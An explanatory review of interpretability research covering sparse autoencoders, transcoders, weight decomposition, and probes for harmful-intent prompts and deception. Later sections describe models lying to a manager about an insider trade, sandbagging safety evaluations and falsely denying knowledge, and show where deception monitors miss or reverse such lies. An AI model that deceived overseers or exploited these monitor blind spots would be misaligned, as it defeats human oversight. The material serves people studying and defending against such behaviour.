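Nobody has shown how often real networks are like this. When a commenter said that the post contained no conclusive argument, one of its writers agreed and said this was why the title includes "may be doomed". Several other replies are also persuasive. A layer's activations are a sensible place to start because they contain all the information that later layers get from it. A dictionary that divides concepts differently from the network may still help people identify which concepts are present, which would already be a great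 advance.

The response to this last point was that the neurons also contain everything, with no reconstruction error, and that the whole purpose of a decomposition is to work out from the later computation which combinations matter. This is a fair response if the goal is to reverse-engineer the network, but an imperfect translation could be enough to find out whether a model represents some dangerous concept at all.

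### Decodable and used

The same problem applies to probes. In the squaring network, the first unit minus the sixth equals x, so a linear probe can separate positive inputs from negative ones without error. But the output is the same for 3 and −3, so the network doesn't use the sign. Likewise, a probe that identifies lies perfectly in a test set could be detecting something that doesn't affect what the model does next.

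This may not matter for a monitor that only reads activations, as long as the property and the behaviour keep occurring together. It matters more to someone who wants to predict the behaviour in new situations or change it by removing the property.

The standard way to test whether a network uses a property is to change that property in the activations, let the network finish its computation, and check whether the output changes as expected. Replacing the squaring network's activations for 3 with those for −3 leaves the output at 9, which correctly shows that the network doesn't use the sign.

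Interventions can mislead too, in several ways:

- *A direction can pass the test by resembling the right one.* A step of length 1 along the second principal component changes the squaring network's output by 4.9, while the same step along w changes it by 5.8. Successful steering therefore cannot establish that the analyst has found the network's own feature.
- *The intervention can create activations that never occur naturally.* Setting the first unit to zero at x = 3 leaves 0, 2, 1, 0 and 0, which no input produces. Arora and colleagues give this as a drawback of replacing activations with zero, and mainly use averages over a dataset instead.
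- *A mechanism can matter even if removing it does little.* Several mechanisms often contribute to a result in parallel, and the others may be enough without it.

The best direction for reading a property may be a poor one for changing it. Suppose an activation is c₁f₁ + c₂f₂, with f₁ = (1, 0) and f₂ = (0.6, 0.8). The probe (1, −0.75) returns c₁ because it is perpendicular to f₂. But to raise c₁ without changing c₂, one has to add f₁. Adding the probe's vector raises c₁ by 1.56 and lowers c₂ by 0.94. The network may therefore use the property a probe detects even if the probe's direction fails to steer the model cleanly.

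### Transcoders and attribution graphs

One response to the Apollo argument is to build a dictionary from what a layer does, not just from its activations. A *transcoder* predicts an MLP's output from its input through a large set of sparse latents. For the squaring network, it would have to predict x² and would gain nothing by representing the sign of x. But it would still need many latents to approximate the square, and it can inherit structure from the data. For example, if an MLP only rotated a curve that the network did not otherwise use, a transcoder would still break the curve into latents. The Apollo researchers accept that ordinary transcoders have these problems.

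Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a *cross-layer transcoder* at Anthropic. If xᵢ is the residual stream at layer i, the latents of that layer are

aᵢ = JumpReLU(Eᵢxᵢ)

and the predicted output of the MLP at layer j adds up contributions from that layer and all earlier ones:

ŷⱼ = D₁ⱼa₁ + D₂ⱼa₂ + … + Dⱼⱼaⱼ

Training minimises the prediction error over all layers plus a sparsity penalty. The largest version, for Claude 3.5 Haiku, had 30 million latents. In a small 18-layer model, replacing all the MLPs at once with a 10-million-latent version left the most likely next token unchanged on half of the test prompts. The test was fairly hard because the researchers chose prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence.

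To study one prompt, they keep the original attention patterns and add back whatever the transcoder fails to predict, so that the output matches the model's exactly. They also fix the factors that rescale activations between layers. One latent's direct effect on another is then linear, equal to the first latent's activation times a fixed weight, and each latent's input is the sum of the effects that reach it. An *attribution graph* shows these effects as arrows from the prompt's tokens through the latents to the output. Pruning the graph typically removes about nine in ten of the latents and other nodes and loses 20% of the explained behaviour. For "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", the graph has three main paths, one from each of the last three words.

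The researchers also intervened on the original model, because two models can produce the same output through different mechanisms. The influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first latent. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after an intervention but got much worse over many layers.

The graphs also do not show why attention moved information from one position to another. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off at "Aunt", the graph traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" but omits the important step, in which the model finds that word because it followed "Aunt" before. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph also omits how the model identified 1945 as the correct answer.

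*Error nodes* represent what the transcoder failed to predict. They have no incoming arrows, so any path traced backward to one ends there. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a garbled request for password-stealing software, nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. Such prompts differ from the transcoder's training data, as would many of the attacks a safety team most wants to understand.

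Graphs normally show only active latents, but a latent's inactivity can also be decisive. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, latents for known people and facts suppress "can't answer" latents. Explaining why the model made up an answer therefore requires explaining why the "can't answer" latents were inactive. Transcoders also split features. Ameisen and colleagues found twelve prompts that the model completes with "during", but no latent was active on all twelve.

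Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* compares circuit tracing with a circuit already found by other means. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 Small should continue with a number above 11. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien found neurons that promote years later than the starting year and suppress earlier ones. A cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 latents also found relevant latents, with much less manual work, but the result was less clean. The highest-ranked latent promoted years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it could favour 62 even after 90. Another affected the output only when the starting year was 11, more like an entry in a lookup table than a comparison. Goodfire selected the latents using a single prompt, and averaging over many prompts might have given a cleaner result.

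### Circuits made of plain neurons

Neurons are part of the network's own computation, so a circuit made of them has no reconstruction error and needs no extra training. As the opening section described, about 200 neurons were enough for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Arora and colleagues then tried a task that Anthropic had studied with transcoders, asking the chat version of the same model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They traced the answer to 257 neurons. They read automatic descriptions of these neurons, picked out 23, and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital".

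Changing the activity of five of the six groups changed the model's answer as expected. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 such questions, weakening or strengthening a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

These results seem to conflict with those of Ameisen and colleagues, who found that transcoders beat neurons on every measure they used. But in that comparison they ignored neurons whose activity fell below a threshold, and Arora and colleagues point out that nobody had run the same gradient-based tracing on neurons as a baseline. The two groups also measured different things. Arora and colleagues mainly tested how few neurons can reproduce a behaviour, while Ameisen and colleagues also scored how interpretable the units are. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that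 a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They also removed 12 neurons from their circuits by hand.

### Decomposing the weights

The Apollo post suggests another way out, which is to decompose the weights. A weight matrix W can be written as a sum of simple parts,

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part reads the activation along the direction v and writes its result along u. In the squaring network, the output weights form a single part that reads along w, so the method would find the right direction immediately.

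A large matrix can be decomposed in many ways, and the difficulty is choosing one. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) looked for a decomposition in which each input needs only a few of the parts, and recovered known mechanisms in toy models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to a complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. During training, the method searches for the combination of supposedly unneeded parts whose removal most damages the output, and adjusts the decomposition until removing even those parts does little damage. This guards against parts that look unnecessary only because other parts can compensate for their removal.

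The resulting parts were about as interpretable as transcoder latents and showed less feature splitting. The method also applies to attention, where it found parts spread over several attention heads. As a demonstration, the researchers edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions, and the effects were predictable.

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) decomposes weights in much larger models by using activations again. Each part of the weights shares a sparse latent with a dictionary of activations and is used only when that latent is active. The researchers decomposed one matrix in each of three models, the largest of which was Qwen-3-8B. To test the parts, they gave a language model four text examples on which one part was active and one example from another part, and asked it to find the odd one out. It succeeded 62% of the time for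 a matrix in Gemma-2-2B, but only 20% of the time with parts from the earlier method, which is no better than guessing.

But Cao and colleagues left out the training against damaging removals because it had mixed or negative effects in their tests. They also rely on a sparse dictionary of activations, which might bring back the merging and splitting that weight decomposition was meant to avoid.

| Method | Largest model | What it covered |
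|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoders (Ameisen and colleagues) | Claude 3.5 Haiku, size undisclosed | All MLPs, but not the formation of attention patterns |
| Neuron circuits (Arora and colleagues) | Gemma 2 9B | Chosen tasks |
| Weight decomposition (Bushnaq and colleagues) | 67 million parameters | The whole model |
| Weight decomposition with activations (Cao and colleagues) | Qwen-3-8B | One weight matrix |

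Weights alone may not be enough for safety work. One commenter on the Apollo post observed that someone could know all of a classifier's weights and still not know whether it is safe, because that depends on what the two classes are. Identical weights could be harmless on one kind of data and dangerous on another.

### Does everything a network computes have a direction?

With all these methods, researchers are still looking for parts that people can list and label. Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind writing in a personal capacity, separates two claims behind this search. The weak claim, which Smith considers well supported, is that networks represent many properties as directions. The strong claim is that a network's whole computation consists of such features, each with a meaning people can understand, so that a large enough catalogue would describe the network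 completely. Smith thinks this is probably false.

Part of the case is that it is hard to say what counts as a single feature. "Dog" might be one concept or a collection of breeds, and a larger dictionary can always divide it further, until each training example has its own latent. Even a genuine variable may have no meaning outside the computation that uses it. For example, a counter that tracks how many times a step has been repeated corresponds to nothing in the input or output, so reading the texts on which it is active would not reveal its role.

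Describing different parts of a network may also require different dictionaries for the same activations. Suppose a model represents 1,000 animals in a space of 50 attributes, such as size and furriness. Some circuits use the elephant direction to look up facts about elephants, while others respond to the size of animals or houses. A circuit that reads size connects to all 1,000 entries in a dictionary of animals, while a circuit that reads "elephant" connects to all 50 entries in a dictionary of attributes. Combining the two dictionaries does not help, because each already accounts for the whole activation.

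The part of Smith's argument most relevant to safety draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can have knowledge or a goal without representing it explicitly. The chess program AlphaZero may prefer one move to another because of a long search through possible continuations, with no internal variable that holds the reason. Bacteria act as if they had the goal of reproducing, but the goal is only the combined effect of many separate behaviours. If a language model pursued a goal in this way, a probe or an SAE might have no "goal" direction to find. Decomposing the weights might reveal the separate behaviours, but someone would still have to recognise the goal they produce together.

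Smith offers this as a possibility and does not claim to have found such a goal in a language model. Smith works on SAEs and considers them useful for finding particular examples of worrying behaviour, since many important properties have explicit representations. Smith objects to declaring a model safe just because a catalogue of its features contains nothing dangerous.

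## Harmful intent in user prompts: probes against sparse dictionaries

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published results from testing SAEs on the practical safety task of detecting prompts in which a user asks for something harmful. They expected SAEs to have an advantage on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe restricted to a few meaningful latents should be less able to exploit accidental patterns in its training data than a probe on raw activations. The raw probe performed better anyway, and the team gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority afterwards.

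### The Google DeepMind experiment

The activations came from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B IT, a chat model. A prompt counted as harmful if its request was harmful, whether or not the model would refuse it. The 4,046 training examples combined a public collection of harmful requests with a collection of ordinary instructions. To make the task harder, the researchers wrapped some harmful requests in text meant to get past the model's safeguards, and placed harmful-looking text inside tasks that made it harmless.

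The 3,850 OOD examples came from other datasets, including one of prompts that look toxic but are not. These examples also used wrappers and harmless tasks that did not appear in the training set. Where the wrappers differed in strength, the researchers trained on the weaker ones.

A *dense* probe, which can use every number in the raw activation, had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and about 0.999 on the OOD data. Single latents did much worse and could not fit even the training set. Fine-tuning the SAE on chat conversations helped a lot. Its best latent then sometimes came close to the dense probe but never matched it.

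The researchers then trained probes on 2 to 50 latents. With five or so latents or more, most of the gap closed. With about 20, the probes fitted the training set and were nearly perfect on new examples of the same kind. They did distinctly worse on the out-of-distribution set, while the dense probe did not. Two ways of choosing the latents gave similar results. Probes could therefore largely recover harmful intent from the dictionary on familiar prompts, but the dictionary did not represent it explicitly.

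### What the reconstruction loses

Perhaps 50 latents were too few. To check, the researchers trained a linear probe on the SAE's whole reconstruction x̂. Apart from a constant, the score of a probe with weights w is

w·x̂ = z₁(w·d₁) + z₂(w·d₂) + …

where dᵢ is the direction of latent i, so the probe can draw on every active latent. On the raw activation, the same weights would also pick up w·e, the contribution of the reconstruction error e. The table shows how far the AUROC fell when a probe had only the reconstruction.

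| | Training set | Test set of the same kind | OOD set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SAE | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| SAE fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The loss was negligible on familiar prompts, so testing only those would have missed the larger loss on the OOD set. There, a fall of 0.048 means that the SAE probe misranks about one in 20 pairs of a harmful and a harmless prompt, compared with one in 1,000 for the dense probe. Smith and colleagues conclude that the SAE discards some relevant information.

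Because both probes learned from the same training examples, the control can't rule out that a signal remains in the reconstruction but is too faint for a probe to learn from those examples. Fitting a probe to reconstructions of the OOD prompts themselves would show whether the signal is there.

In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic trained classifiers to detect prompts seeking help with biological weapons. A classifier trained only on the reconstruction error did about as well as one trained on the latents or the raw activations. The researchers did not investigate why, but suspected that the sparsity penalty shrinks the latents and leaves part of each feature in the error. Where the latents alone did worse than the raw activations, adding the error removed the difference.

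### Four explanations for the gap

Smith and colleagues considered four reasons why sparse probes did worse, and suspect that several apply.

Harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few concepts. The failure of single latents is consistent with this, and so is the vagueness of the label, which depends on the labellers' values. A reader of the post suggested that the model might represent a slightly different notion of harm. An SAE that found this notion could then score lower than a probe trained on the benchmark's labels. But if the labels were arbitrary, the dense probe would be surprising in how well it generalized to other datasets. Complexity also cannot explain the gap in *SynthSAEBench* (2026), where each target is a single known feature. Probes on the raw activations had an average F1 score of 0.974 there, and the best SAE design reached about 0.88.

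A second possibility is that the SAE has the right concepts but learned them badly. The clearest evidence comes from a much simpler task, detecting the phrase "living room". In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a latent that did this with an AUROC of 0.99, but only 0.64 when they translated the prompts into French. The latent was labelled "mentions of living rooms", but it responded mainly to the English words and not at all to the French ones.

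Alternatively, the dictionary may lack some of the necessary directions. The loss in the reconstruction supports this, as does the finding that fine-tuning on chat data closed about half the gap between sparse and dense probes.

Finally, the dictionary may represent misleading patterns as well as relevant ones, and limiting a probe to a few latents then does not steer it towards the relevant ones. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, collected 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets of attacks and ordinary text. A classifier identified a prompt's source dataset with 97% accuracy from SAE latents and 89% from raw activations. Fomin then trained detectors for malicious prompts, leaving out one dataset at a time. Among the 50 most heavily weighted latents in Llama-3.1-8B, 28% lost at least half their weight when some dataset was left out.

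Removing such latents helps only a little. In Fomin's tests, it changed the results by less than one percentage point, apparently because other latents carried the same patterns. Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank latents by relevance and removed the least relevant. This raised the out-of-distribution AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052 on two tasks, much less than the total drop from familiar to shifted data.

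If the second or third explanation is right, better SAEs could close the gap. The first is more serious for anyone who hopes to find harmful intent by reading labels, because it implies that even a perfect SAE would have no single latent for harmful intent.

### How much depends on the SAE's training data

The *refusal direction*, a related concept, shows how an SAE's training text affects what it can represent. It is the difference between a chat model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, computed it for Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat from 64 pairs of instructions. They then trained two SAEs on this model with identical settings, including 32,768 latents and 400 million training tokens. One used general text, mostly from the web, and the other used chat conversations.

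The two SAEs differed only modestly in how much of the variance they explained on chat text (75% and 81%), but a single latent from the chat SAE approximated the refusal direction better than 32 latents from the general SAE. The chat SAE's most important latent was active at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. The general SAE's most important latent was often active at the end of the assistant's answers and had no clear connection to refusal. The general SAE also had a latent for harmful subjects, but it responded to individual words.

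Kissane and colleagues suggest that harmful instructions are too rare in web text for training to assign them one of the SAE's roughly 32,000 latents. The rare features in the tests with known features had the same problem. The training text mattered more than the model version, since an SAE trained on the base model's activations on chat text represented the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations on general text. This evidence comes from one small model, with one SAE for each combination of model version and text.

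In the DeepMind experiment, however, better training data did not bring the SAEs up to the dense probe's performance. Smith and colleagues tried retraining them from scratch on chat data, fine-tuning existing ones, and adding the probe's own prompts to the fine-tuning data. These variants all did about equally well.

### More than a hundred other tasks

Harmful intent might be a task that SAEs handle badly, so Kantamneni and colleagues ran a broader comparison on 113 yes-or-no tasks with Gemma-2-9B. The tasks ranged from predicting whether a headline made the front page to judging whether one statement follows from another. For each task, they trained a probe on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes. The baselines were five kinds of classifier on the raw activations.

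The researchers chose a method for each task using separate validation data, because choosing by test score would favour whichever side had more methods. They did this once with the baselines alone and once with SAE probes included, then compared the test scores. With plenty of balanced data, SAE probes were chosen on 14 of 113 tasks, but including them slightly lowered the average test score.

SAEs might be more useful when a dense probe is hard to train. The researchers therefore varied the number of examples from 2 to 1,024 and made one class up to 19 times as common as the other, but including SAE probes did not improve average performance. SAE probes also had no advantage in a direct comparison with up to half the training labels flipped at random. On eight tasks with shifted test data, such as translated prompts or altered names, they often generalised worse than ordinary probes. Apollo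 Research also found that SAE probes did worse than ordinary ones on deceptive behaviour, which the next section covers.

*AxBench* (2025) distinguishes the quality of a latent from the quality of its label. Its concepts come from the automatically generated labels of Gemma Scope latents, so each concept has a latent that supposedly tracks it.

| Method | Average AUROC for detecting a concept |
|---|---|
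| Latent with the matching label | 0.695 |
| Latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| Difference between class averages | 0.942 |

Choosing the latent with labelled examples closed about nine-tenths of the gap to the linear probe, so most of the original failure came from relying on the latents' labels. Kantamneni and colleagues describe one badly mislabelled latent, which identified Italian places with an AUROC of 0.989 but was labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors".

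Labels matter for steering as well. Jørgensen and Hansen (*Steering LLMs?*, 2026) labelled latents by matching them to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Using these labels, steering with SAE latents did nearly as well on *AxBench* as LoRA, which trains a small addition to the model's weights, but still worse than prompting. However, anyone with labelled examples for choosing a latent can also train a probe on them.

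### How far to trust the dense probe

Other experiments found that dense probes for harmful intent can fail badly on new data, despite the AUROC of 0.999. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the activations of seven models, each time using one harmful and one harmless dataset. Accuracy was above 98% on familiar data but between 0% and 43% on two unfamiliar collections of harmful requests.

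The probes had learned how harmful requests were phrased. When the researchers replaced the harmful content of requests with something innocent but kept the sentence structure, the probes classified only 8–37% of the new requests as harmless. Rewording these requests raised the figure to 83–100%. A simple classifier based on word counts did nearly as well as the probes on data like their training data, so a high score on such data was possible without detecting harm.

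The DeepMind training set was better protected against probes that rely on alarming words, because it contained harmless tasks built around harmful-looking text. Such a probe would have misclassified these tasks during training. The measures also differ, because accuracy, unlike AUROC, depends on a threshold, and a shift in the data can push most scores to one side of it.

Fomin's results fall between these extremes. A dense probe on Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.996 when its training data included prompts from every dataset. On datasets left out of training, it scored 0.912 and the SAE probe scored 0.838. A deployed dense probe will therefore probably do worse on new attacks than on familiar ones, though it may still beat an SAE probe.

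### Combining evidence from many tokens

Evidence of harmful intent can appear anywhere in a prompt, so a detector has to combine readings from several tokens. Bricken and colleagues took each latent's highest value across the prompt and trained a classifier on these maxima. On synthetic test prompts, it did slightly better than a classifier trained on raw activations. The advantage was larger on prompts they had translated or encoded, with an AUROC of 0.96 compared with 0.90. On prompts written by people, the raw-activation classifier did slightly better. Bricken and colleagues presented these results as preliminary.

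Kantamneni and colleagues point out a problem with the comparison. The classifier on raw activations also used maxima across tokens, taken separately for each number in the vector. The axes of the residual stream have no special meaning, so the result depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. For example, if two tokens have the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), taking the maximum on each axis gives (1, 1). Rotating the axes 45 degrees clockwise, taking the maxima there and rotating back gives (1, 0).

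A fairer baseline learns which tokens to pay attention to. For activations x₁, x₂ and so on, Kantamneni and colleagues computed

score = a₁(v·x₁) + a₂(v·x₂) + …

The vector v determines what the probe measures at each token. The weights a₁, a₂ and so on are positive and add up to 1, and a second learned vector q makes them larger for tokens where q·x is large. SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets when both used only the last token, and on 19.6% when the SAE probes could use maxima over all tokens. The share fell to 8.7% when the baselines could also combine tokens, using the weighting described above.

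Smith and colleagues saw little benefit from pooling in the DeepMind experiment. They suspect that the model gathers information about harmful content at the token that ends the user's turn, so a probe at that position already has access to most of the relevant information.

### Unknown concepts and flawed datasets

The dense probe's success in the DeepMind experiment was partly due to an SAE. In an early version of the experiment, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers found that the harmless prompts included questions, while the harmful ones were all instructions. They removed this difference and others in formatting before training the final probes. Without the SAE, the dense probe might have learned to detect question marks, and its OOD score would probably have been lower.

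Bricken and colleagues found a similar flaw. Their latent-based classifier treated a latent for academic formatting instructions as strong evidence that a prompt was harmless. When they added such instructions to 300 harmful prompts, both this classifier and the one trained on raw activations rated nearly all of them as harmless, so inspecting the latents had revealed a weakness in a classifier that did not use them. Phrases they found by inspecting the raw classifier's own coordinates were far less effective.

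Ordinary probes can also reveal such flaws. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, an SAE latent for punctuation showed Kantamneni and colleagues that the AI texts usually ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. They later found the same pattern by running an ordinary probe over millions of tokens of other text and checking where it scored highest. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* (Kantamneni and Engels, 2025) still reports that SAEs were considerably easier to use for this. Kantamneni and Engels also expect the ordinary probe to miss a flaw when it is only the probe's second or third most important cue.

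Some researchers think detection is the wrong test of SAEs. SAEs are attractive mainly because they can find concepts nobody thought to look for. Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce sparse probes that generalise better than dense ones. On this view, the DeepMind experiment tested whether classifiers do better when they rely on few concepts, not whether SAEs find the right concepts.

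Marks would prefer tests in which a person chooses which latents a classifier may use, based on what they mean. This could help when no labelled data can separate two explanations. For example, a model that reports what it believes and one that reports what its human supervisor believes may give the same answers on every example the supervisor can check.

Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, replied that SAEs should help with tasks people care about, and that such a large gap suggests they failed to find the right concepts. He agreed that SAEs' best uses so far are discovery and generating hypotheses. The reconstruction result supports Nanda on one point, because it does not depend on using few latents and so a preference for sparse probes cannot explain it.

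### Have newer SAEs changed the picture?

Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight types of SAE from 2023 and 2024, including Matryoshka SAEs, and found that newer designs were slightly better at detection, but the trend was not statistically significant. In *SynthSAEBench*, a Matryoshka variant came closest of the SAE designs to the supervised probes but did not match them.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a collection of SAEs and transcoders for the newer Gemma 3 models. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* (Google DeepMind, 2025) says that every SAE trained on a base model has a version fine-tuned for the chat model, which addresses the main weakness that Kissane and colleagues had found. Basic SAE research remained a low priority for the team, but McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gemma Scope 2* that they released the collection because SAEs were increasingly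 being used to study complex behaviour and circuits.

Fomin tested one of these SAEs on Gemma-3-27B, where the SAE probe beat the raw probe. The table gives accuracy on datasets left out of training, weighted by dataset size.

| Model | Raw activations | SAE latents |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.8% | 74.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.0% | 81.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 68.3% | 76.2% |

This is the best result for SAEs on malicious prompts so far, but it comes from a single comparison. That comparison also uses accuracy, so part of the advantage may come from where the classification threshold was set. The Gemma SAE was also no less prone to misleading patterns, since 44% of its 50 most important latents depended heavily on a particular dataset.

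The averages also hide large differences between kinds of attack. One dataset contains malicious instructions hidden in the output of software tools. On Llama-3.3-70B, the SAE probe caught all of these attacks, while a raw probe at the same layer caught 29%. The raw probe did better on attempts to extract a secret password, catching 86% against the SAE probe's 78%. A developer would therefore have to compare the two probes on the kinds of attack the system is likely to face.

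## Lies of different kinds: what a deception probe picks up

A linear probe is the smallest possible feature basis, a single direction learned from training examples. Like the probes for harmful intent, a deception probe may pick up accidental differences between those examples. Lies also differ in why a model tells them and what they are about. A direction that separates one kind of lie from honest answers can score another kind as less deceptive than honest answers.

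### Probes trained on instructions to deceive

The best-known deception probes come from Apollo Research. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) wanted to detect the intention to deceive, which a check for false statements can miss. They used the same simple factual statements as the model's responses to two instructions, one to pretend to be an honest person and one to pretend to be a deceptive one. Because the responses are identical, the probe can only distinguish the two cases by what the instruction changed in the activations.

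Researchers then tested the probe on much longer scenarios. In one, a model playing a stock trader acts on an illegal tip and tells its manager that the trade was based on market analysis. In another, a model deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation (sandbagging). The probe had an AUROC above 0.96 on datasets like these. But it also gave high scores to some completely honest responses, and later work found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play.

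The choice of instructions matters most in this recipe. For *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, the factual statements, the layer and the tokens. The instructions explained 71% of the variance in performance, and no other factor explained more than 3%. With this model, Apollo's instructions gave an AUROC of only 0.52 on sandbagging and 0.37 on one set from MASK, a benchmark of lies told under pressure. Instructions about being dishonest under pressure raised the MASK score to 0.70.

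Across ten datasets, probes trained with Apollo's instructions averaged 0.69, and those trained with the best single alternative averaged 0.72. Choosing the best instructions separately for each dataset raised the average to 0.80, but this is an upper limit because Natarajan and colleagues chose them by their test scores. Probes trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore contained information that separated the lies from the honest answers, and most of the directions learned from instructions missed some of it.

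### How Liars' Bench sorts lies

Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025) built *Liars' Bench* to test detectors on many kinds of lie. It contains 72,863 lies and honest responses that four open-weight models wrote. A statement counts as a lie only if the model believes it is false, so honest mistakes are excluded. A model's belief is defined as whatever it consistently asserts when nothing pushes it to lie.

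The benchmark sorts lies by motive and by whether they are about the world or the model itself. Some prompts encourage the model to lie, while "inherent" motives cover lies it tells without such encouragement. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz et al., 2026) lists these categories with the scores of the benchmark's own probe, which was also trained on honest and deceptive instructions. The table shows the probe's results at layer 20 of Llama-3.3-70B.

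| Dataset | What the model lies about | Motive | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | Itself, such as whether it is an AI | Encouraged | 1.00 |
| Instructed deception | Facts about the world | Encouraged | 0.95 |
| Insider trading | Its reasons for a trade | Encouraged | 0.93 |
| Gender secret | Whether it knows the user's gender | Added by fine-tuning | 0.45 |
| Harm-pressure choice | The answer to a hazardous question | Inherent | 0.41 |
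| Harm-pressure knowledge report | Whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question | Inherent | 0.12 |

The probe did well where the prompt encouraged lying, as in its training data. But this pattern does not hold at layer 40, where a probe trained in the same way scored 0.94 on the last dataset and only 0.34 on insider trading.

The last dataset is the hardest for other methods too. The model sees a multiple-choice question about a hazardous subject and must say only whether it knows the answer. It lies if it denies knowing an answer it gives correctly elsewhere. A language model that reads the transcript was the best detector on the benchmark overall, but it could not detect these lies, because "I do not know the answer" reads the same whether or not it is true.

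A probe with a good AUROC may still be unusable as an alarm. The layer 40 probe ranked the false denials well but caught none of the 139 lies when its threshold was set to flag 1% of answers to ordinary instructions. It caught 32% of the lies on average when the threshold was set separately for each dataset to flag 1% of that dataset's honest answers. If one response in a thousand were a lie, a monitor with those rates would raise about 1,000 false alarms in 100,000 responses and catch 32 of the 100 lies.

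### Scores that are reversed

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested whether different training data, deeper layers, more flexible probes or SAE latents would improve deception detection. They added 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, to training data like that of Liars' Bench. They tested the probes on four Liars' Bench datasets, using activations from Mistral-Small-3.1-24B at 20% and 66% of the model's depth.

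| Dataset | Linear probe, 20% depth | Linear probe, 66% depth | Upper bound, 66% depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Gender secret | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harm-pressure choice | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

On the false denials in the last row, the probe gave the honest answer a higher deception score than the lie in 87% of pairs, so its ranking was reversed rather than random. At the default threshold, the probe caught at most 1% of these lies. More flexible probes, including one that could use products of coordinates, did no better. All the probes that read the responses scored between 0.12 and 0.19.

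Flipping the probe's sign would raise the score of 0.13 to 0.87 but lower the score on the convincing game from 0.84 to 0.16. Anyone using the probe as a monitor would therefore have to know what kind of lie to expect before they could interpret its output.

The upper bound comes from a different measurement. After the response, the researchers added the question "Was your last response deceptive?" with the answer "No" already filled in, and read the activation at the last token. They trained a probe on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half. The question may have led the model to compute something it had not computed while answering, so the score of 0.95 does not show that the signal was present in the original response.

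Another of their probes makes a fairer comparison, because it read the same follow-up token at the same depth but was trained on the ordinary lies. Its AUROC on the false denials was 0.12, and changing the training examples raised that to 0.95.

### Truth and polarity

Statements with "not" in them offer a simpler case of reversal, and here researchers know much more about the cause. Probes trained to separate true from false affirmative statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", often fail on negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained this with two directions. They approximate the activation for a statement as

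a = μ + τt_G + τpt_P

Here μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P does the same for affirmative statements, but with negated ones it is the false statements that lie further along it.

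If a probe learns only from affirmative statements, the difference between its two classes is 2(t_G + t_P), so it mixes both directions. For negated statements, the difference between true and false is 2(t_G − t_P). Projecting this onto the probe's direction t_G + t_P gives

2(‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²)

The probe therefore works on negated statements if t_G is longer than t_P, fails to separate true from false if the two are equally long, and swaps the two labels if t_P is longer.

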